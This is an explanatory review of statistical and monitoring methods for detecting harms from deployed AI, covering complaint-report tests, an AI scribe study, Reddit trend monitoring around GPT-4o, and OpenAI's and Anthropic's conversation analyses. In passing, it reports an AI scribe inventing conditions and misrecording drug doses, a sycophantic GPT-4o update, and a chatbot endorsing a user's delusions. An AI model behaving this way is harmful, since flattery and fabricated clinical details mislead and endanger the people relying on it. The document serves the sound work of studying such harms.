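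The method also assumes that the group's share of the population is known, which is a strong assumption for many AI products. Lenders in the United States record applicants' race, sex and age, but a chatbot company may not know these things about its users, and a charity collecting reports about the chatbot knows even less. If the group in the first example really made up 25% of applicants instead of 20%, the guaranteed relative risk would fall from 1.4 to 1.12. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of such base rates a general limit on reporting systems for AI, and want access to usage statistics.

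Finally, the comparison only detects unequal harm. If a chatbot update harms everyone equally, each group's share of the reports will match its share of the users, however many reports arrive. With β = 1.75, the test also can never flag a group that makes up more than 57% of the population, since its share of the reports cannot exceed 100%. The groups can be based on something other than demographics. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest using different batches of a medicine as the groups, and an AI company could likewise compare users of different model versions, provided it had not moved everyone to the new version on the same day.

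### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who wants to detect harm early will keep checking them. Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. If nothing is wrong, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten tests at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is eventually certain, because random variation has to cross the test's threshold only once.

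A sequential test avoids this by demanding stronger evidence. The version that Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend works like a series of bets:

1. Each group starts with an imaginary pot of $1.
2. Before each report arrives, the algorithm bets part of every group's pot that the report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β × p.
3. The pot grows if the report does come from the group, and shrinks if it does not.
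4. The algorithm flags a group when its pot reaches the number of groups divided by α, the acceptable chance of any false alarm.

If a group's share of reports is at or below β × p, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no strategy can make money on average. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance that the pot will ever reach K dollars to 1/K, no matter how often anyone checks it. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the target is $290. Each harmless group's pot has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching it, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

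Each report from the group multiplies its pot by 1 + λ(1 − βp), and each other report multiplies it by 1 − λβp, where λ sets the size of the bet. In the example with a limit βp of 35% and λ = 0.5, these factors are 1.325 and 0.825. If the group's true share is 35%, they average out to 1. If its true share is 50%, the pot typically grows by about 4.6% per report and reaches $290 after about 127 reports. Testing 115 groups instead of 29 would raise the target to $1,150, but reaching it would take only about 31 more reports because the pot grows exponentially. The real algorithm adjusts λ after each report, using only the reports seen so far.

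Dai, Gradu and colleagues also try a simpler test, which flags a group when its number of reports exceeds the limit by a safety margin. In the same example, with 29 groups, the group would need about 424 of the first 1,000 reports to be flagged, instead of 350. One version, the finite-sample Z-test, guarantees the false-alarm rate from the first report onwards but uses the same wide margin for groups of every size. If the limit for a small group is 20 reports in 1,000, the group needs about 94 to trigger an alarm. Under the asymptotic Z-test, which adapts the margin to the group, it needs only about 41, but the guarantee is approximate and holds only once there are many reports.

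### Replaying the vaccine reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran all three tests on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The CDC data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex separately, so the researchers multiplied the two to estimate each group's share of the vaccinated population.

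They chose β in a different way here, because they wanted to know whether a group had suffered any harm at all. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of a group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members do so, both as multiples of the average reporting rate in the population. The share of the group that suffered harm is then at least

(β − f) / (t − f),

provided that t is larger than f. This is above zero whenever β is larger than f. They assumed that f was at most 2 for every group, and so began with β = 2. It is statistically valid to rerun the test later with higher values, which indicate more severe harm.

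Each cell shows the number of reports before the alarm, and the date in 2021.

| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 | Boys 12–17, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) | 302 (15 May) |
| Asymptotic Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) | 324 (18 May) |
| Finite-sample Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) | 612 (6 June) |

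All three tests flagged young men first. With β = 2, the betting test would have raised the alarm three months before the CDC's advisory committee met. It would also have flagged teenage boys on 8 May, two days before the FDA extended one of the vaccines to children aged 12 to 15. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting test found a harmed group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the orders.

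These dates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers already knew which symptom to examine. They suggest that published case studies would have pointed to myocarditis in early 2021. If nobody had suspected it, an administrator might have had to test a thousand symptoms at once. In the betting example above, this would raise the target to $290,000 and the number of reports needed from 127 to about 283, which is still feasible for a database as large as VAERS. The researchers also treated the population shares as fixed, although the mix of vaccinated people was changing as eligibility widened.

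A more serious problem is that the test can't show why young men had myocarditis after vaccination unusually often. Myocarditis is more common in young men anyway, as Gargano and colleagues point out, so they would probably have filed more than their share of these reports even if the vaccines had been harmless. To attribute the cases to the vaccines, CDC needed the health records and the expected rate of the illness. Dai, Gradu and colleagues cite an estimate of that rate of at most 2 cases per million doses, far below the 40.6 reports per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29.

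An alarm in March would still have been useful. CDC's rapid review of patients under 30 covered only reports from 1 May onwards, and CDC could have started it weeks earlier if it had been warned about young men.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

Mortgages were a harder test. In 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of The Markup, an American news site, found large racial disparities in loan approvals from 2019, even after controlling for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used the same data, limited to conventional loans from three of the largest lenders. They divided the remaining 183,000 applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income.

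No real complaints were available, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, which the researchers consider unlikely, those with the worst finances complained most. They ran each simulation 100 times. The table gives averages for the betting test, with the true relative risk of the first group it flagged.

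| Who complains | Highest b of any group | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups that did suffer more harm, even when many complaints came from people the lender may have had good reason to refuse. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made it 11 to 26 times slower. The finite-sample Z-test did worse. With β = 1.8 and mostly healthy applicants complaining, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 runs. The asymptotic version was much faster, needing only 60 to 85 reports with β = 1.2, but it tended to flag less severely harmed groups. In one setting, the flagged groups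 had an average relative risk of just 1.05, though this is so far below the results for neighbouring values of β that it may be a fluke or a misprint.

The results are also better than the theory guarantees. With β = 1.8 and b = 2.7, the formula guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, which is not evidence of extra harm. Even in the second simulation, the lower bound is only 0.78. Dai, Gradu and colleagues consider their values of β generally reasonable because b was much lower for most groups than for the highest group. However, an administrator would not know which groups were the exceptions. The high relative risks in the table are encouraging, but they come from one data set in which the disparities were large and already known.

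The simulated applicants also had an advantage over real ones because they all knew they could complain. A real applicant may not realise that an algorithm made the decision, or that people with similar finances received loans. As Gailmard and colleagues observe, reports are useful only if people can recognise that a reportable event has occurred. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while users report other problems voluntarily. Mandatory reporting would help with failures that a developer can see in its own records. For discrimination in lending, it would probably help more to tell every refused applicant that an AI system was involved and where to report a suspected error.

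### A hospital's AI scribe

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried part of the idea in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, which studied software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors in a large US hospital system could choose to use a scribe made by the company Abridge, and could type comments about a particular note into the app. The researchers analysed 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025.

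Only 467 appointments, or 0.93%, led to a written comment. The researchers used software to group similar comments, removed 77 that were unrelated to safety, and grouped the remaining 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded wrong doses, and left out details of how a patient should taper off a drug. Other doctors reported that it had invented conditions, omitted discussions of the risks of surgery, or attributed a caregiver's words to the patient. A doctor who notices one wrong dose may regard it as a slip, but 72 comments give the hospital good reason to check medication instructions in particular.

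The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine. It appears to reflect one sleep specialist who commented very often, so it doesn't show that the scribe is unusually bad at sleep medicine. To limit such effects, the researchers kept at most ten comments per doctor. A sleep medicine group still appeared, with 13 comments, so at least one other doctor must have contributed to it. A cap reduces the influence of a frequent commenter, but it also discards evidence from someone who may just be more careful than everyone else.

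The silence of the 415 doctors, out of 470, who never left a comment is even harder to interpret. Some may have had no problems, while others probably corrected the notes without commenting. In a separate survey covering several brands of scribe, some doctors praised the accuracy of the notes and others complained of invented diagnoses and extensive editing. The hospital therefore cannot convert the 72 comments on medication into an error rate. To estimate one, it could compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the appointments, if it has them. If reviewers found medication errors in 30 of 1,000 notes, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%, whether or not any doctor had complained.

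The study covers individual reports and aggregation, but not the third part of the proposal. The researchers analysed the comments in hindsight, with no sequential test and no threshold that would oblige the hospital to act. They hope to build a system that identifies safety problems in real time. They do not say when the medication errors began or whether anyone corrected them, so readers cannot calculate how long detection or response took.

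The comments also came only from doctors. A patient who receives the wrong tapering instructions may never see the note, or may assume the doctor wrote it. If the doctor misses the mistake too, nobody will report it.

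## Finding a slow change in public posts: emotional reliance on ChatGPT

People who would never file a report about an AI product may still describe it online. They often post because they like the product, so their posts can contain signs of a harm they do not recognize. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is one example. Someone who turns to ChatGPT for comfort every night may feel better, but may also be drifting away from friends or putting off treatment. There is no agreed way to measure this reliance, it has no obvious starting point, and users have little reason to complain until the chatbot changes.

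Companies have the best records of how people use chatbots, and outsiders rarely see them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about everyday use, and that most recent studies come from industry. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses public posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study covers three years and includes 137,154 posts by 89,346 users, after excluding very short posts and those with fewer than two comments. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, and only 32 users had more than 50 posts, so a few frequent posters can't explain the trends.

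### Turning posts into trends

The researchers did not start with a list of harms to search for. They let software find the topics, in four steps:

1. An OpenAI model converts each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each list from a stock of 128 components, using only four per post. Because it has to be so economical, a component usually comes to represent one recognisable topic. Researchers call these components features.
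3. A language model reads posts in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".
4. The language model decides three times whether each post fits the description, and the majority decision counts.

The researchers discarded 42 features, mostly because they were too vague or were about image generation or product releases. For each of the other 86, they calculated the feature's share of each day's posts and smoothed it over 30 days.

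They then listed twelve major OpenAI releases and fitted a line to each feature that could bend only on those dates:

share on day t = b + Σ gⱼ × max(0, t − Tⱼ).

Here b is the starting share, Tⱼ is the date of release j, and gⱼ is the change in slope on that date. The term max(0, t − Tⱼ) is zero before the release and equals the number of days since the release afterwards, so a release can affect the share only after its date. If a topic makes up 1% of posts until a release and then gains 0.1 percentage points a month, it reaches 2% ten months later. The fitting procedure keeps only the release dates that noticeably improve the fit. The researchers repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the posts and called a change in slope stable if it appeared in at least 50.

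### The rise after May 2024

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy made up 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 and 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends bend upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both.

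The date of the bend is somewhat uncertain. It appeared in 79 of the 100 resamples for therapy and 63 for attachment. The line could bend only on the twelve listed dates, and the nearest alternatives were 10 January and 30 July 2024, so the procedure could not have placed a bend in March or June even if the rise had begun then. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature on 29 April, two weeks before GPT-4o, and a chatbot that remembers its user might well encourage attachment. Dai, Garcia and colleagues mention memory and do not claim to have proved a cause, although they find it striking that so many related features bend around this time. It seems fairly safe to date the start of the rise to around the middle of 2024, but much less safe to attribute it to GPT-4o alone.

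Most of the topics do not depend on the choice of method. When the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with each of two older methods, 83 of the 128 features had a one-to-one match in one and 76 in the other. All three methods found the therapy topic.

### A monitor that runs every day

Finding a trend in three years of data is easier than noticing it as it begins, so the researchers designed a monitoring algorithm called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) and replayed the posts through it in order.

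To set PuLSE's baseline, the researchers trained a smaller set of 64 features on the forum's first 16 weeks, up to 23 March 2023, and recorded the software's error in rebuilding those posts from the features. As new posts arrive, PuLSE runs two kinds of sequential test, using the same betting method that flags groups with too many complaints.

One test checks whether the features still describe what people write about. It looks for evidence against the assumption that

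error on new posts ≤ β × baseline error.

With β = 1.05, PuLSE raises an alert once there is strong evidence that the error has grown by more than 5%. The software then learns new features from all the posts so far, and their error becomes the new baseline. This happened only three times, on 9 September 2023, 4 April 2024 and 18 April 2025.

The other test checks whether a particular feature has grown. An analyst chooses which features to track, and PuLSE looks for evidence against the assumption that

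share of new posts ≤ β × average share before tracking began.

If 4.0% of earlier posts touched on therapy, an alert requires strong evidence that the share now exceeds 4.2%.

The features split a fixed false-alarm allowance, α, as the groups do in the complaints test. With α = 0.1, a feature's pot must reach $10 if the analyst tracks it alone, $30 if there are three features and $640 if there are 64. The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 10% until the analyst changes the list. An analyst can replace a feature at any time, such as after a new release. The new feature takes over the old one's allowance, and its test uses only later posts, so the posts that first drew attention to a topic never count as evidence that it is growing. The tests for retraining have their own allowance, which PuLSE spreads over an unlimited series of tests so that, on average, at most 10% of retrainings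 are unnecessary.

A false alarm here means only that the share has not really grown by more than 5%, so a correct alarm can still be about something harmless.

### What the October 2024 alert depended on

PuLSE raised its alert on 29 October 2024, for a feature described as emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant. This was 169 days after GPT-4o's release and about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. The software had learned the feature in April 2024, and the date assumes that an analyst was tracking three features, with β = 1.05 and α = 0.1. Other features and settings give other dates:

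| Feature | Test began | Alert if tracking 1 feature | Alert if tracking 3 | Alert if tracking 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 13 May 2024 | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 16 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 4 Mar 2024 | 26 Oct 2024 | 13 Nov 2024 | 7 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 4 Mar 2024 | 29 Nov 2024 | 10 Jan 2025 | 17 May 2025 |
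| AI consciousness and sentience | 4 Mar 2024 | 30 Dec 2024 | 8 Feb 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 13 May 2024 | 5 Mar 2025 | 4 Apr 2025 | 28 May 2025 |

Detection depends heavily on the quality of the feature. The original set from March 2023 included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never raised an alert, even when tracked alone. The researchers suspect it was too weak or failed to capture how people later wrote about therapy. The September 2023 set had only the broader feature "medical and psychological advice", which would have delayed the alert until January 2025. The alert came as early as October partly by luck, because PuLSE happened to retrain less than six weeks before GPT-4o came out.

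It also depends partly on hindsight. Dai, Garcia and colleagues picked the therapy features by hand, when emotional reliance was already a well-known problem. They concede that gratitude would have raised an alert at about the same time, but that it is unclear whether anyone would then have thought it important. The table partly answers this objection, because an analyst who tracked all 64 features would not have had to guess which ones mattered, and would still have received the therapy alert on 16 December, four months before the sycophantic update.

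The analyst would still have had to pick out the alert about emotional reliance from the others. In the three-year analysis, 16 of the 86 features grew significantly, including hallucinations, error messages and lost conversations. With β as low as 1.05, many of these would probably have raised alerts too. The researchers give alert dates for only a handful of features, so it is hard to judge how much work it would have taken to sort through them. A higher β would produce fewer alerts but delay the important ones.

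### Who knew what, and when

An early alert is most useful if the people who can act do not already know about the problem. Dai, Garcia and colleagues compiled a public record of what OpenAI and the press knew:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o includes about 300 words on people treating the model as human and relying on it emotionally |
| 25 October 2024 | The Washington Post runs a story on people using chatbots for therapy |
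| March 2025 | OpenAI publishes a four-week experiment on how a chatbot's design affects users' emotions |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic update |
| May 2025 | Rolling Stone publishes the earliest story the researchers found on psychosis linked to ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and Sam Altman comments on emotional use |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's economists report that 1.9% of messages concern companionship or social-emotional issues |

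The researchers write that PuLSE could have detected the rise months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the impact. This claim is weaker than it sounds because, by their own record, OpenAI had described emotional reliance as a possible risk two months before the alert, and the Washington Post story appeared four days before it. The alert would still have added evidence that emotional use was growing, since most press coverage at the time relied on personal stories and OpenAI's system card did not establish how common reliance was.

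Whether the alert would have shortened the detection delay depends on when OpenAI noticed the issue, and accounts from the company differ. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" personal and mental-health use "for the past year or so". If so, the company had recognised the issue before October 2024, and the delay was in responding to it. But Jason Kwon's remark that users' emails in March 2025 "got it on our radar" suggests that OpenAI's leaders noticed much later, in which case the alert would have given them four or five extra months. The researchers claim only that the information was there, "if anyone had been paying attention", and avoid saying what OpenAI should have done.

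### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained on r/ChatGPT. The researchers counted 4,898 posts from 7 to 14 August. Of these, 1,332 expressed frustration with the new version, objected to losing GPT-4o or complained of lost conversations. The researchers found emotional engagement in at least 406 (30.5%) of those complaints, and contrast this with the small share of ChatGPT messages that show it.

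The true share could also be lower than 30.5%, despite the "at least". Only 164 of the complaints, or 12.3%, had the therapy or companionship label. The other 242 came from a finer sorting of the remaining complaints. They consist of 73 that expressed grief or emotional loss and 169 that either told emotional stories about a companion or criticised emotional limits on the model. Someone can object to such limits without being attached to a chatbot.

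The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users rely on it for comfort. If all 20 complain about a new version, and so do 49 (5%) of the other 980, those 20 users account for 29% of the complaints. OpenAI's 1.9% measures how much of the traffic was emotional, but not how many people it came from or how much it mattered to them. A user could send a hundred messages about work and two seeking comfort that mattered far more. The share of complaints shows that the change upset many emotionally engaged users who post on Reddit, but it does not show how common such users are or whether relying on GPT-4o had harmed them.

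OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it for good in February 2026. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, many saying the newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, ran each five times per model, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

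| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The small difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

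The change users reported may still have been real. All three models scored close to the top of the empathy scale, which left little room for differences to appear, and the scripted users could not react to a model's tone like someone who had talked to it for a year. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o. But the crisis scores are a useful warning for anyone who monitors complaints, because an update can upset users and still make some of them safer.

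### Google's search across Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched much more of Reddit for a much wider range of harms. The team, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. One of Google's Gemini models picked out about 575,000 posts on AI harms, including serious anxieties about AI. It then extracted short concepts from the posts, merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The computing cost about $3,500.

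To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. Of the flagged posts, 35 were about AI harm, and so was one of the unflagged posts, so they report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. That recall is misleading for the whole collection, because unflagged posts made up half of the sample but 90% of the 5.7 million. If the model missed 1 in every 50 unflagged posts, it missed about 104,000 harm posts and found about 400,000, a recall of roughly 0.8. This estimate is also uncertain because it rests on a single missed post. The share of unflagged posts that are about AI harm could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%, which puts the real recall between about 0.4 and nearly 1.

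A precision of 0.70 implies that about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harm. The team chose a broad filter and expected later sorting to remove the mistakes, but only about 22,000 posts ended up under "other". Many of the other mistaken posts are probably in the largest category, user frustration and dissatisfaction, which covers 45% of the posts and includes many routine complaints. Psychological distress covers 14%, including 19,100 posts about addiction or dependency and 5,393 about severe mental-health crises or self-harm.

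The team describes three kinds of change over time. Posts about privacy and security problems with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, increased steeply in early 2026. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many from workplaces, made up a steadily growing share of posts. Posts about grief over losing an AI companion came in spikes, the largest in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and February 2026, when it retired the model. Smaller spikes followed when Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, restricted users under 18 and later removed its older models.

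Rowe and colleagues say that their method can reduce the time needed to detect harms from months to days. The grief posts appeared within days of each change, but this is an easy case, because OpenAI knew exactly when it had replaced GPT-4o and could hardly have missed the reaction. For harms that grew gradually, the team has no starting date to measure a delay from. The team also ran the analysis after the 18 months were over, with no alarm threshold and no comparison with when anyone else noticed each harm. The low cost makes weekly searches realistic, and a live trial would test the claim much better.

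The choice of forums is another problem. The team selected the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of AI harm posts in May and June 2026, then looked back to January 2025. Forums chosen for their many complaints at the end of the period will tend to show a rise, even if complaints across Reddit stayed level. A forum whose users complained a lot in early 2025 and then lost interest could be missing altogether. The number of harm posts per month rose throughout the period, but because of how the forums were chosen, the rise is weak evidence that harm increased.

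### What a rise in posts can mean

A topic's share of posts can grow without anyone writing more about it. If a forum has two posts about therapy among 100 a day, and the total falls to 50 because people lose interest in other subjects, therapy's share doubles from 2% to 4%. Dai, Garcia and colleagues report that the total number of posts did not follow the trends they found, and that the mix of new and returning users stayed fairly stable. A loss of interest in other subjects is therefore unlikely to explain the trends on r/ChatGPT.

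Changes in what people find worth posting are harder to rule out. Programming fell from 5.0% of posts to 1.6% and studying from 5.1% to 1.2%, although people clearly hadn't stopped using ChatGPT for either. These uses had become ordinary, or people had moved to specialised forums to discuss them. The researchers accept this, and interpret a rising share as a sign that users find a topic more novel or more emotional. For therapy, the posts could understate or overstate the growth in use. Fading novelty should have reduced the number of posts, so use may have grown even faster than they suggest. But people may also have become less embarrassed to admit to it, or news stories may have prompted them to share their experiences. News stories are a better explanation for 2025 than for the summer of 2024, when the subject had received much less attention.

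Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general population, as both teams acknowledge. If the mix of users stays the same, this affects estimates of how common a harm is more than estimates of whether it is growing. But a harm could grow among older people or people who do not write in English without appearing in the posts at all. Posts also overrepresent harms that people can trace to their own experience. More than 70% of the posts collected by Rowe and colleagues concern harm to the person writing. When the team compared its categories with an expert list of 24 types of AI risk, none matched environmental harm or the concentration of power.

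Some of the posts are not written by people. Long passages of poetic prose, apparently written by AI, rose from 1.0% of r/ChatGPT in January 2023 to 6.8% in April 2025. A post may still be a sign of attachment if a user pasted in a chatbot's answer. Automated accounts that pose as users are a bigger problem because the trends are based on few posts. On a typical day the sample had 107 posts from the forum, so 3% is about three posts, and one person with a script could double that number. The minimum of two comments offers little protection, since a script can also write comments. Having many different authors is less reassuring, too, if someone can create new accounts at will. Neither team estimates how many of its posts were written by a machine.

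Even an honest and accurate count of posts would not measure harm. About 20% of the therapy posts were also personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found a similar mixture when they read Reddit discussions closely. People valued a listener who was always available and did not judge them, but the discussions also revealed dependency and unreliable advice. A rising count combines people the chatbot helped, people it harmed and people who experienced both. Rowe and colleagues describe posts as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm, and leave to future research the question of whether users' anxieties reliably predict harm.

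Some independent evidence suggests that emotional use of ChatGPT has grown, and not just talk about it. Chowdhury and Garimella, whose work Dai, Garcia and colleagues cite, analysed ChatGPT conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found the same upward trend. Learning how often such conversations go badly requires reading a large sample of them, which so far only the companies can easily do.

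## Estimating rare harms in private conversations

AI companies can search private conversations, which outsiders can't read, for harms that users never mention in public. Software has to do most of the searching because there are too many messages for people to read. The most worrying conversations are very rare, so even software that is nearly always right can flag many more false cases than real ones.

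### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of serious trouble in a given week. The rates below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which applied those rates to about 800 million weekly users.

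| Signs in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, for instance through delusions, and mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers in the last column would count some people twice. Nobody diagnosed these users, so the figures cover possible signs of trouble, not confirmed cases.

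The results depend heavily on definitions. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. For emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. Only 0.03% of messages suggested heightened attachment. OpenAI's economists had found that about 60 times as many, 1.9%, concerned companionship or social-emotional issues.

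A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent each week, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week.

Some of the clinicians whom OpenAI consulted graded over 1,800 of its models' replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This is only moderately good, since two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement about replies also does not show how reliably clinicians can tell from someone's messages whether that person is ill.

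OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. For example, the rates it forecast in 2026 by simulating deployment measure how often replies break its policies, not how many users are in distress, so they can't be used to update the figures in the table.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose software checks 100,000 conversations, of which 100 (0.1%) involve a certain harm. It flags 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

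| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8%, are real cases. The software is wrong about just 1% of the harmless conversations, but there are 999 times as many of them as real cases. A company that reported the flagged share as its result would overstate the harm elevenfold. If it knows the error rates, it can correct for them:

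true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001.

This gives the right answer because the assumed error rates are exactly right. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the same 1,089 flags imply a true rate of 0.21%, more than twice as high. If it is 98.9%, the formula gives a rate below zero, because false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the software raised. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.11%.

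To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations. To measure it precisely enough to estimate the true rate to within a fifth of its value, they would have to check about 1.2 million.

Checking the flagged conversations takes much less work. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and find 83 real cases, the true rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%, provided the sensitivity is 90%. The sensitivity is harder to check, since only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case.

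Counting users instead of conversations makes false alarms a bigger problem. If software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 ordinary messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. That is about 14 times the share of users whom OpenAI counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Software with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1% of messages, a hundred times the share OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania, so the company must have used a much more specific method or corrected its count. But it gives no error rates with its estimates, so an outsider cannot tell whether 560,000 people a week is about right or several times too high or too low.

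A small study can check every flag by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model to search 391,562 messages from 19 people's chat logs. The model flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts and 133 for violent ones. Two researchers read every flagged message and confirmed 69 for suicidal thoughts and 82 for violent ones, so 38% of the flags for violence were wrong. The researchers had set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, which tends to increase missed cases, and they did not search the unflagged messages thoroughly enough to say how many cases the model missed.

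### How Clio summarises conversations

Checking by hand requires someone to read other people's private conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio so that its staff could learn about the use of its chatbot, Claude, mostly without doing this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
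2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and puts conversations with similar numbers into the same cluster.
3. A model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any whose description still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, into broader categories that analysts can browse.

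The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. But Clio's privacy safeguards carry no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, studies how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

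Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but Tamkin and colleagues accept that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, and a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000, analysts need a sample of about 500,000 for the harm to form its own cluster. Even in a sample that large, a conversation in which Claude endorses someone's delusions about physics may be grouped with other conversations about physics instead of with other cases of the same harm.

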